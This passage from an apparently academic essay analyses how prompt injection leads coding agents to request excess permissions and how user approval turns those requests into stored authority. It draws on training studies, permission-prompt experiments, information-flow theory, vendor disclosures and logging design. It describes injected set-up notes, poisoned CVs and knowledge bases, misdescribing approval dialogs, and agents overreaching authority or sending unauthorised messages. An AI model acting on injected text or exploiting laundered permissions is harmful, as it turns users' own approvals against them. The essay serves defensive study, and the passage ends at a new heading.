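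Differences between models suggest that training can help. Claude Sonnet 5 made half as many sufficiently wide requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two ran in different harnesses. Sonnet 5 often finished the task another way, such as by rebuilding missing information from other local files.

Targeted training has produced larger improvements under controlled conditions. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with a reward that penalised excess authority. On 500 held-out tasks, the share of runs with an excess-authority error fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share that completed the task safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, so the model did not reduce errors simply by doing less. These results come from the best of three trained versions. On a smaller set of tasks, that version had a safe-completion rate of 97.63%, compared with about 86% for the other two. Tu and Tu also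 wrote the training and test tasks for the same simulated environment. They conclude that training adds a layer of protection but does not replace permission gates and sandboxing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that training also has a limit in principle. They extend contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, to agents' actions. The theory holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, for example norms about who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. An attacker can make a false claim that would make a harmful action appropriate if it were true, and an agent that rejects every claim of that kind will also reject true ones.

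Their formal argument compares two states of the world. In w⁺, the action is appropriate. In w⁻, it is not, but an attacker has arranged for the agent to observe exactly the same things. Since the agent cannot tell the states apart, it acts with the same probability p in both. It wrongly acts in w⁻ with probability p and wrongly holds back in w⁺ with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1:

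p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the errors therefore has a probability of at least one half. Training can change p but cannot reduce the sum.

Suppose w⁺ is a project that needs the sample data and w⁻ is the stranger's project, with the same note in both. If the action is a request for that single download, a model that never asks will fail the honest user, while one that always asks will serve the attacker. But a rule covering all 20 network operations is too wide in both projects, so a model can learn never to request it without failing either user. Training could in principle remove the 19 operations that come from excessive scope, but the remaining download still depends on whether the note is true, and that one connection may be all the attacker needs.

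Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem is conditional. It doesn't prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment, and a trusted source of evidence can distinguish the two states. In the reporting case, the agent could try running the project without the data and discover that it works. Training agents to make this check is useful, but the check offers less protection when the attacker controls the whole project and not just the note.

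They also suggest resolving the uncertainty by asking the user. That makes sense when an email assistant needs to know whether the user has agreed to something, because the user knows the answer. In the reporting case, the user doesn't know what the project needs and has to rely on the reason the agent gives.

Their experiments show how strongly false context can affect an agent's actions. In one, a model repeatedly rewrote emails to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message the user had not authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The assistant was instructed to send messages without asking the user first, so the experiment doesn't measure how often false context leads to a permission request.

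Another experiment suggests that training against one kind of attack can make a model worse at handling a different kind. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, SecAlign replied in 88.2% of cases and the original model in 54.0%. The experiment compared only two models, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer only possible explanations for the difference.

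Explicit limits from the user were more effective, as they were in the trials by Qu and colleagues. Across 100 email scenarios, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised external messages in 34% of cases. When the user added that external communication needed their approval, it sent none. The same sentence reduced the rate for GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%.

Under a limit of this kind, the agent is supposed to ask before it acts. Qu and colleagues likewise describe the cautious agent in the tidying scenario as removing the junk and asking about everything else. For most overreach, asking is an improvement because the user can refuse. But in the reporting case, an agent that has learned to ask when in doubt will still ask the user for network access.

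## Why users say yes

In the reporting case, reading the reason more carefully would not help the user, because a legitimate project could prompt the same request "to fetch the sample data".

### What the user can infer from a reason

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate. Let H mean that the request is hostile, in the sense that an attacker's text led the agent to make it, and let r be the rationale. Written in odds, the rule is

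P(H | r) / P(¬H | r) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(r | H) / P(r | ¬H)]

The left side is the odds that the request is hostile after the user reads the rationale. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often hostile requests include this rationale with how often honest ones do.

Suppose 1 permission request in 1,000 is hostile. If hostile and honest requests come with the same reason equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that a request is hostile is still 0.1% after the user reads the reason.

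Now suppose the user spots a cue that is ten times more common in hostile requests, such as an unfamiliar web address that appears in half of the hostile requests and 5% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are hostile and 999,000 are honest. The cue appears in 500 of the hostile requests and 49,950 of the honest ones, so only about 1% of requests with the cue are hostile. A user who refused every request with the cue would reject about 100 honest requests for each hostile one, and would still let the other half of the attacks through.

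The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| How common the cue is in hostile requests, compared with honest ones | Probability of hostility if 1 in 1,000 requests is hostile | The same if 1 in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 times commoner | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 100 times commoner | 9.1% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 times commoner | 50.0% | 91.0% |

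The wording of the rationale is unlikely to be a strong cue, because an attacker who learns that users distrust a phrase can plant a different story. The width of the requested permission looks more promising, but Yang and colleagues' results don't give a likelihood ratio for it because they include no honest projects with comparable obstacles. Evidence from outside the request, such as a trial run without the data, can be a stronger cue.

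A low probability doesn't settle whether to approve, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let L be the loss from approving a hostile request and B the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is the better choice when

P(H) · L > P(¬H) · B

If the chance that a request is hostile is 1 in 1,000, refusing makes sense only when L is more than 999 times B. If a refusal loses the user ten minutes of work, approving a hostile request would have to lose them more than about 167 hours. Stolen credentials could plausibly do that much harm, but an unwanted table of data would not. A wider permission raises L without changing the probability that the request is hostile, so even a user who suspects nothing can have good reason to allow the download once and decline the lasting rule.

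### Reasons in phone permission prompts

A reason may make users more likely to agree even if it tells them nothing about an attack. Researchers have tested this on phones, where developers can add a sentence explaining why an app requests access to something such as the camera or the user's location.

In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied the reasons developers give for permission requests, soon after Apple introduced these explanations on the iPhone. Xu's course slides about the study, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, report that 568 participants approved 74% of requests that came with a reason and 66% of those without one. The researchers also invented an app called Party Planner and wrote 14 reasons for its request. Participants rated some reasons more highly than others,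 but approval rates did not differ significantly between reasons.

*Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) gives the same account of the result. It reports a full sample of 772 people, or about 55 for each of the 14 reasons if everyone took part and the researchers divided them evenly. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between two reasons. The study is therefore better evidence that having a reason matters than that the content of the reason doesn't matter.

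*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of giving a reason for a permission request and of when the request appears. The 473 participants used interactive mock-ups drawn from a set of 30 Android apps, each with a goal to achieve, such as setting up a conference call. Each participant answered four requests, all from different apps. Two came as soon as the app opened and two came when the app needed the access, and one request in each pair gave a reason. The researchers wrote every reason as "This app requires access to your {permission} to {list of purposes}", filling in a purpose that suited the app.

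Participants approved 74% of requests made at the start without a reason and 92% of those made at the moment of need with a reason. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73, and asking at the moment of need multiplied them by 1.48. Agents nearly always ask in the middle of a task, so the effect of a reason at the moment of need is the relevant one. Applying the two odds ratios to the 74% suggests that a reason raised approval of requests made at that moment from about 81% to 92%.

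Participants also felt better informed when they had seen a reason, but only 49% of their answers correctly recalled all or part of it, and 45% were unrelated to it. The effects on approval remained when Elbitar and colleagues looked only at people who had recalled at least one reason, so inattentive participants don't account for the whole effect. The app's developer supplies the reason, but 37% of participants thought it came from the phone's operating system.

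The largest of these experiments found no effect. Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from three imaginary apps. A wallpaper app did not need the user's location, a local news app needed only the general area, and a ride-sharing app worked best with the exact position. Some participants saw requests with no stated reason. Others saw an informative reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising.

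Berke and Johnson found no effect of the stated reason on whether people refused a request. For the wallpaper app, 40.9% refused when the request gave no reason, 43.8% when the reason was informative, 43.9% when it was empty and 42.1% when it mentioned advertising. Only 32% could identify the last reason they had seen, and the analysis found no effect in that group either. The kind of app did make a large difference. Across all versions of the request, 42.9% of participants refused the wallpaper app, 16.9% the news app and 2.4% the ride-sharing app.

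Smith and Jain (2027) report the same null result in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, but their description and number of participants closely match the earlier study's, so this is probably the same experiment rather than a second confirmation. Most of the 323 Android developers they also surveyed supported making reasons compulsory, although a recurring worry was that apps would give dishonest ones.

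These results conflict on whether a reason raises approval. This may be because participants in the two earlier studies answered requests both with and without reasons and could compare them, while Berke and Johnson's control group never saw a reason. Their experiment also covered only location, and people may have grown used to such prompts over the years. It is also unsettled whether the content of the reason matters. CISPA, the German research centre where Elbitar works, says of her 2025 study *The Power of Words* that the user's answer often depends largely on the wording.

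People approve requests that fit what they are trying to do, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to agents. Besides the differences between apps, Elbitar and colleagues found that the odds of approval roughly doubled with each point on a seven-point scale of how clearly participants already understood why the app needed the permission. Berke and Johnson also cite field research in which one of the main reasons people refused location access was that they believed the app would work without it. In the reporting case, a download fits the job of getting a project running, and the user has no reason to think the project would run without the data. The stranger's note makes the request look more like the ride-sharing app's than the wallpaper app's.

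Other features of the phone studies apply less well to agents. Phone permissions cover familiar things such as the camera, but users need technical knowledge to judge a command pattern. People may suspect that an app's developer wants their data, but an agent is working on a task they gave it, and refusing its request can delay that task. The confusion about who wrote the reason could be worse with agents, because the model writes it but a stranger may have supplied the facts in it. None of the phone experiments tested a false reason that came from a third party, and Elbitar and colleagues explicitly excluded misleading developers from their study.

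### People deceived through their agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant worked with an agent on three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led a recruitment agent to overrate the candidate. In another, an email led a mail agent to send out personal information and then delete the evidence. In a third, a coding agent recommended a malicious software package because the researchers had put a false developer guide in its knowledge base.

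Participants saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start of the session, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious and made them acknowledge it. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something, all participants | IT and coding professionals | Other participants |
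|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues report that far fewer people, 2.7%, correctly identified the attack. That figure seems to apply to the notice at the start, because elsewhere they compare it with 17.2% for the interrupting alert, though they give the measure a different name there.

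The three groups have 101, 103 and 99 people in the paper's text, but 183, 60 and 60 in its tables. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, a higher percentage than the paper reports for any of the three warnings. The percentages for the warnings are therefore probably shares of single tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. The ranking of the warnings is easier to trust than the exact rates.

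Every task contained an attack, so the study measured how often people noticed attacks, but not how often they would have been suspicious of honest work. Without that second rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio or tell whether the alert made people better at recognising attacks or simply more suspicious of everything.

The alert helped most where people could easily check the result. In the cover letter task, 40% noticed something with the alert, compared with 6.3% with only the notice at the start, and in a web search task, 50% did, compared with 9.8%. The gains were much smaller in the email task (15% compared with 9.3%) and in a travel task where the agent had inflated the price of a competing taxi service (15% compared with 7.9%). Checking whether a downloaded project needs a certain file is probably closer to these harder tasks, since the user would have to read the code or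 test it.

The alert interrupted the user because the agent's output was suspicious. An approval dialog also interrupts the user, but it appears whether or not an attacker is involved, so most of the time the request is harmless.

Participants who missed the attack often trusted agents more after seeing reminders or alerts, and several said the warnings made them feel safer. An approval dialog might have the same effect if users take it as a sign that somebody has thought about security, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

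Technical expertise offered no visible protection. In the task with the malicious package, none of the IT and coding professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output without questioning the process behind it. This is plausible, but some groups had as few as 21 people and differed by only a few percentage points, so chance could explain the differences. The evidence gives little reason to expect programmers to be much better at noticing attacks, though it doesn't establish that experts are worse.

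How often people said they checked an AI system's output also had little bearing on whether they noticed attacks. Three quarters of participants said they checked often, but they noticed attacks at almost the same rate as everyone else (8.26% and 8.22%). One student said they checked the first few results and trusted the rest. People who judged the output inconsistent with what they expected did much better, noticing 24.3% of attacks compared with 6.9%. This is hardly surprising, since spotting an inconsistency is a large part of noticing an attack. In the reporting case, the request is consistent with the note, the failed download and the user's own aim.

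### Approval as a habit

Each participant in that study dealt with three tasks, but Anthropic estimates that someone who works with a coding agent all day may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many people click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. If q is the share of requests that are hostile, the overall approval rate is

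a = (1 − q) · a_honest + q · a_hostile

where a_honest and a_hostile are the approval rates for the two kinds of request. With q at 1 in 1,000, the last term can contribute at most 0.1 percentage points. Users who refused every hostile request and users who approved every one could both have an overall rate of 97%. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the hostile requests, would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude asks them to approve a plan, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that the same users are willing to say no. It is weaker evidence that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may mean only that they want a different approach.

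A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked a far larger share of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is not much higher than the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work.

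The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but it may also have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position. If it didn't, testers who approve quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the command appeared.

The overall figure may also not reflect ordinary use. The testers were not using their own machines or risking their own files, which could have made them careless. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were openly dangerous. A request to download sample data would look much more innocent. Anthropic designed the experiment to compare human review with its own product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

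Approving quickly can be a reasonable response to so many prompts. If reading each request carefully takes 20 seconds, reading 1,000 takes more than five and a half hours, and at the assumed rate only one of them is hostile. When that request comes with an ordinary reason, even careful reading may not expose it. Users also don't learn from experience to slow down. In the reporting case, the download works and the project runs after the user approves, so they see no sign that they made a mistake.

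Many users stop some of the permission questions by approving commands in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.

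People wrote these rules themselves, so the 49.5% doesn't show how often they accept a rule that an agent proposes. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure comes closer, but it combines two different decisions. Turning off the checks stops the agent from asking about anything, while "don't ask again" is the answer an attacker would need from the user in the reporting case.

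None of these studies measured how often people approve a wider scope when injected text has shaped the request. In Li and colleagues' tasks, no agent asked for more access; Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands; and Yang and colleagues assumed that the user had approved. A direct test would give people legitimate and malicious requests with equally convincing reasons, and record one-time approvals separately from lasting rules. Programmers working on their own projects would be the most informative participants, because they have something to lose and may know what the project needs.

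## How approval turns the request into valid authority

Before the user in the reporting case answers, someone reading the agent's prompt from the top could see how the stranger's note led to the failed download, and how that led to the request for network access. If the user accepts a lasting rule for the download program, the harness stores that rule and relies on the user's approval in later checks.

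### What the harness keeps

Claude Code stores a permission as a short line of text, such as `Bash(npm run test *)` in Anthropic's example settings file. The line doesn't include the reason the user saw, the task they were working on or the files the agent had read.

Activity logs record a little more. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the main fields that Codex logs for each decision on a tool call: the tool's name, the outcome, and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration. Claude Cowork's log marks each decision "accept" or "reject" and records its source, such as `user_temporary` or `user_permanent`.

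These entries would all be accurate in the reporting case, because the user did allow the access. They would also be the same if the user had thought of the rule without any prompting. To see why, describe an approval as (π, x, D), where π is the rule the user accepted, x is the task, and D is the set of untrusted texts that influenced the request. The harness stores the rule and drops the rest:

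(π, x, D) ↦ π

In the reporting case, D contains the set-up note. If the user had come up with the rule on their own, D would be empty, but the harness would store the same π. A later check that looks only at the stored rules can't distinguish these two histories, however well its developers write it.

Laundering happens when a user approves a request shaped by untrusted content and the approval hides that influence. The resulting permission is genuine but its origin is hidden, as with laundered money.

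Two recent papers use the word "laundering" for related failures. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies claims that an action is authorised. Software components pass such a claim along but drop the warning that nobody has verified it. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses the word for cases where the harness does something other than what the user approved, which can happen without an attacker. In the reporting case, the harness does exactly what the user approved.

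### Approval as endorsement

Information-flow security tracks how data influences other data inside a program. Each piece of data carries a label, and only two are needed here, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The notation a ⊑ b means that information labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. Trusted information may flow anywhere, so T ⊑ U, but untrusted information may not flow into trusted places, so U ⋢ T.

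The strictest policy, noninterference, forbids untrusted data from having any effect on trusted data, and few useful programs could satisfy it. A password checker, for example, has to act on a guess from an untrusted user. Languages for information-flow control therefore include an explicit step called endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define it as treating information "as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it".

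The model wrote the permission request with the stranger's note in its context, so the request is labeled untrusted (U). The harness acts only on permissions labeled trusted (T). When the user approves the request, they endorse it, which changes its label from U to T.

Some endorsements carry little risk. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, an agent sorts an untrusted email into one of a few known categories and then trusts the category. The sender can influence which category the agent picks but can't add a new one. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), an agent can endorse a value that the user wrote in the task, or one from a short list of correct values already in the model's knowledge. Neither rule would let the agent endorse the address in the set-up note, because the user never mentioned it and it reached the model only through the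 stranger.

*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) acknowledges that endorsing a value gives the attacker some control, and its definition of a secure program excludes attacks through endorsed values. Laundering has a similar effect on an agent's permissions. Once the user approves the request, the attacker's influence no longer counts as a violation, so any protection has to come from restricting when a program may endorse.

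### The condition that the reporting case breaks

The best-known restriction of this kind concerns secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust declassification*, introduced the rule that an attacker who interferes with a program must learn no more than one who only watches it. Declassification means deliberately releasing secret information, as a password checker does when it reveals whether a guess was right. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that breaks the rule:

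p := u × s

The attacker can read p and change u, and wants to know the secret s. If the attacker leaves u at its initial value of zero, p is zero and reveals nothing about s. If the attacker sets u to 1, p equals s.

Network access can work the same way. By adding the note to the published project, a stranger who would otherwise receive nothing from the user's machine gets a connection and anything the agent later sends over it.

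Robust declassification does not by itself limit what a program may endorse. *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, generalised it to programs that also endorse data. Cecchetti and colleagues then added transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read everything in it. Their example is a sealed-bid auction where Bob can't see Alice's bid, but a flawed program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one" and endorses the result as his own. A program with nonmalleable information flow satisfies both properties.

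The reporting case passes the test of transparent endorsement, since the stranger wrote the note and knows what it contains. It fails a more basic requirement in the same type system, which is that a program may endorse data only in a trusted context. The label pc covers everything that influenced whether the program reached its current step. To endorse something up to the label ℓ, the program must satisfy

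pc ⊑ ℓ

The harness needs a trusted permission, so ℓ = T. The agent asked because of the note, so pc = U. The condition becomes U ⊑ T, which is false, so the type system would reject such a program before it ran.

| Condition | What it forbids | The reporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted context | Untrusted information deciding whether an endorsement takes place | Broken when the user accepts |
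| Transparent endorsement | Endorsing a value that may contain secrets its supplier couldn't read | Met, if the request contains only what the stranger already knew |
| Robust declassification | An attacker learning more by interfering than by watching | Broken if the agent then sends private data to the stranger |

The note influenced the user's answer by causing the question to appear and supplying the fact that made "yes" seem reasonable, so the answer should not count as trusted just because the user is. The theorems of Cecchetti and colleagues are about programs, and applying them to a person who weighs up a request is an analogy. The analogy is fair when the user has only the agent's reason to go on, but weaker when the user tests the project first, because the decision then rests partly on evidence that the stranger did not supply.

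More seriously, honest projects also break the condition. Once an agent has read any untrusted file, everything it asks for comes from an untrusted context, so a harness that applied the rule literally could not accept any approvals for the rest of the session. An approval that breaks the condition therefore needs further justification, but it is not necessarily the result of an attack.

Kanniwadi and Myers offer a more forgiving test, because they define security by a program's outcomes instead of its individual endorsement steps. If the auction program were changed to always return zero, the way it endorses the bids would still violate the 2017 definition but not the newer one, since nothing Bob does can alter the result. For a permission request, the equivalent question is whether the user would have granted the same access without the untrusted text. A developer whose employer already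 requires access to that address would have granted it anyway, but in the reporting case there would have been no request without the note.

### How a stored rule outlives its task

A one-time approval makes a single action requested by the attacker look like the user's own request. If the user approves a reusable rule, the harness also keeps no record that the purpose was to fetch some sample data for one project.

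This makes the next attack easier. Suppose a month later the agent reads a hostile file from a different attacker that leads it to use the same download program. If the rule still applies, the harness runs the command without asking. The second attacker doesn't need a convincing story, because the user has already accepted the first one's. Vaughan's description suggests that Codex would log this later action as allowed by the configuration, so an investigator would have to look further back to find the user's approval.

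Wang tested how Claude Code treats a rule from an earlier session. The harness applied the stored rule without prompting the user in all 20 runs. Wang wrote the rule into the settings file rather than getting it from a user in a real earlier session, so the result mainly confirms that lasting rules work as Anthropic documents them. The rules don't record which session produced them, so a harness can't limit a rule to that session.

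Approvals can also pass from one agent to another. In 18 of 19 runs, Wang found that a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) ran a command under a permission the user had granted to the main session. Wang counts this as a failure under his own policy, which ties each approval to one agent and one session, though users may well expect helpers to share the main agent's permissions. In an attack, a subagent could act on a laundered permission without having seen the text that led to it.

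When a model rather than a fixed rule does the later checking, losing a warning can change its decision. Hu asked eleven models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to an analytics dashboard. Each action came with a note claiming that it was authorised, and Hu tested the note with and without a label marking it as another agent's unverified claim. Without the label, approval rose from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Six of the eleven models approved most of the risky actions even with the label.

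Hu also passed the marked claims through an ordinary summariser and a memory step before giving them to each of three judging models. The models then approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the mark was left in place. Losing the warning was only part of the cause, because the models still approved 43% to 48% when a better summariser preserved the wording about verification 98% of the time. But with the mark in place, the same three models also refused between 47% and 100% of the 16 safe requests.

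Most of these models are small, and Hu wrote the main set of actions by hand, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial reviewers. The direction of the effect is more relevant. Nobody had verified the authorisation in Hu's tests, but in the reporting case the user really did grant it, so a reviewing model that learns only of the approval would have even less reason for suspicion.

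### Who is responsible for the approval

A user who validly granted the permission may seem responsible for the result. Vendors have had to take a position on this when responding to reports about their approval dialogs.

In 2025, the security company Checkmarx found that attackers could make approval dialogs in two coding tools misdescribe the action. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the findings in August 2025 and classed them as informational. Microsoft acknowledged a report in October and later closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Checkmarx understood Anthropic to mean that users are responsible for refusing because they have a chance to refuse.

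Wiz's *GhostApproval*, a report that another security company published in July 2026, described approval dialogs in several coding agents that could misdescribe the action. Wiz had informed six vendors, and three of them fixed the problem:

- Google deployed a fix on 22 May 2026.
- Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed on 27 May with an update that it said would reach most customers automatically.
- Cursor released its fix on 5 June.

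Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings.

Anthropic replied a day after receiving its report in February. It called the scenario "outside our current threat model", meaning the product was not designed to withstand such an attack. Anthropic reasoned that users must confirm they trust a folder before starting a session there, and that the user in this scenario had also explicitly accepted the permission prompt. It closed the report as "Informative".

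On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code's edit dialog had included a warning for this situation since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It said it had added the warning after an internal review, and that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. However, Wiz's table of affected products lists Claude Code 2.1.42, a later version that should have included the warning. The published accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

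Wiz is also not a neutral judge of the vendors, since it belongs to Google, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. The fixes don't establish who was responsible, since Anthropic improved its dialog too while maintaining that the decision belonged to the user.

### Testing the position against informed consent

Anthropic has good reasons for its position. The user knows where a project came from, information the harness usually lacks. A developer who runs a stranger's code takes a risk even without an agent. No vendor can check every statement in every file, and a product that overrode its users' decisions would be hard to work with, so at some point the harness has to rely on the user's approval.

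Whether that approval is enough depends on what the user knew. In medicine and research, consent usually counts as informed if a competent person received the relevant information, understood it and agreed freely. Anthropic relies on the user consenting twice, by trusting the folder and by approving the permission prompt, and the two meet these requirements to different extents.

Trusting a folder is consent to a general risk. The user gives it before the agent has read anything, so it can't be informed consent to a particular later request. Anthropic also stores the trust decision for each project, but the project's files can change afterward, for example when another contributor adds a set-up note.

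A user's answer to the permission prompt is specific enough only if the prompt is accurate. Wiz correctly argues that when the dialog names the wrong target, consent is "formally present but substantively empty", because a person who agrees to one edit has not agreed to a different one. Since the vendor controls the dialog, only the vendor can make it accurate. Anthropic's argument fails on this point.

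The reporting case is harder because the dialog shows the real command and the real address, and the only false statement is the stranger's. A person who obtains consent by deception normally can't rely on it, though an honest third party often can. The stranger therefore can't claim that the user agreed to the connection. For example, a surgeon who operates after an outsider has secretly swapped the test results is not to blame for the patient's mistaken agreement.

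The vendor's position is harder to defend than the surgeon's, because its harness had given the model the untrusted file before the request appeared, so the product had access to a relevant fact that the dialog left out. Telling the user might not have changed the answer, since people in the experiments rarely noticed attacks even with a warning. But a vendor that withholds the fact can't say that the user made an informed choice about it.

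A vendor also cannot assume that users review a request carefully before they click to approve it, since few of Anthropic's own testers refused an openly dangerous command. The argument that the user consented is strongest when they approve an accurately described action once, and much weaker when they approve a lasting rule, because the harness will apply that rule to tasks they had not thought of.

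Authorisation and blame are therefore separate questions. The user's approval authorises the agent's connection, and the harness works as designed when it allows that connection. The stranger is still chiefly to blame for the deception. The user is responsible for choosing to run the project and, to some extent, for accepting a broad rule when a single approval would have been enough. The vendor is responsible for what its dialog discloses and for the lasting permissions it offers.

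Surapani and colleagues add that a person should be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, as well as authorise it beforehand. The user in the reporting case would have to show where the request came from to contest the connection.

### What a log must keep

An investigator who finds only "accepted by user" in the log will probably conclude that the user wanted the access. The log has to record several more details for the investigator to trace where the request came from.

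| Question | What the log must keep |
|---|---|
| What did the user agree to? | The dialog as it appeared, with the action, scope, duration and rationale, and the answer the user chose |
| Who wrote the request? | Which parts came from the model, the harness or an outside server |
| What was the task? | The user's own instructions, separate from text that the agent read later |
| What had the agent read? | Every source in the prompt at that moment, with a copy or fingerprint of the exact version |
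| What did the approval lead to? | A link from each later action to the rule that allowed it and the request that created the rule |

Surapani and colleagues use a similar description of a tool call, which includes the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the session and the evidence of provenance. Wang's proposed approval token, a record that ties a permission to its circumstances, has seven fields, including the agent, the session and an expiry time. None of them identifies the content that prompted the request, so the token would show that a permission had moved to another session but not that a stranger's note had led to the request.

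Existing logs contain some of the information needed. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that every Claude Code event carries a user, session and prompt identifier and a sequence number. An investigator could use these to order a session's events and see that the agent read the set-up note before it asked for network access. However, the organisation has to switch this logging on, and by default it leaves out the user's prompts and the tools' arguments. Without the arguments, the log might show that the agent read a file but not which one. Cowork includes full details automatically once an administrator has set up its logging. Newer versions also record the permission mode, an automated reviewer's verdict and a request identifier, according to Anthropic.

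Even a complete list of sources shows only what could have influenced the request, because the model draws on its whole context at once. An investigator who has the saved prompt and access to the same model can go further by running the step again with and without the note. The note's influence is then roughly the difference between two rates:

influence = P(request | note present) − P(request | note removed)

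A model's behavior varies from run to run, so this takes repeated trials. If the agent asked for network access in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note's estimated influence would be 85 percentage points. An accurate installation guide could produce the same figure, so the investigator would still need to check whether the note was true.

Such a test is possible only if somebody kept the original material. Agents condense long conversations, and in Hu's experiments the models that compressed an agent's memory dropped the warning about verification in 36% to 90% of cases. The log therefore needs to keep a copy of what the agent read, stored outside the agent's working memory where the agent can't change it.

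A full copy of the prompt may contain passwords, private messages or a company's code, which is a good reason to leave such details out by default. A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would confirm which version the agent read without revealing the text. But nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, so it would be of little use after the stranger had edited or deleted the note. Keeping an encrypted copy of the untrusted sources would be a reasonable compromise for permission requests that create a lasting rule, because these requests are much rarer than ordinary tool calls and their effects can last far longer.

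## Limiting what an agent can ask for and how long a grant lasts

Logs help investigators find the injected instructions after the harm is done, but a harness can also limit the harm in advance. It can cap the permissions available to the agent, apply stricter rules to requests made after the agent reads untrusted content, and end permissions sooner.

An authority ceiling is the most an agent may be allowed to do in a task, fixed before it reads untrusted content. Call this set K. As before, S is the set of actions the sandbox allows and P the set of stored allow rules. The actions that can run without a question are now

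A_K(P) = K ∩ (S ∪ ⋃_{π ∈ P} ⟦π⟧)

If the user accepts a rule π, the approval-free set grows by at most ⟦π⟧ ∩ K, the part of the rule that lies under the ceiling. In the reporting case, if K contains no network operations, a rule for the download program adds nothing to the set, however convincing the rationale was, so the harness has no reason to show the request. The main difficulty is that K must be chosen before anyone knows what the task involves.

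### How CapScope sets the ceiling

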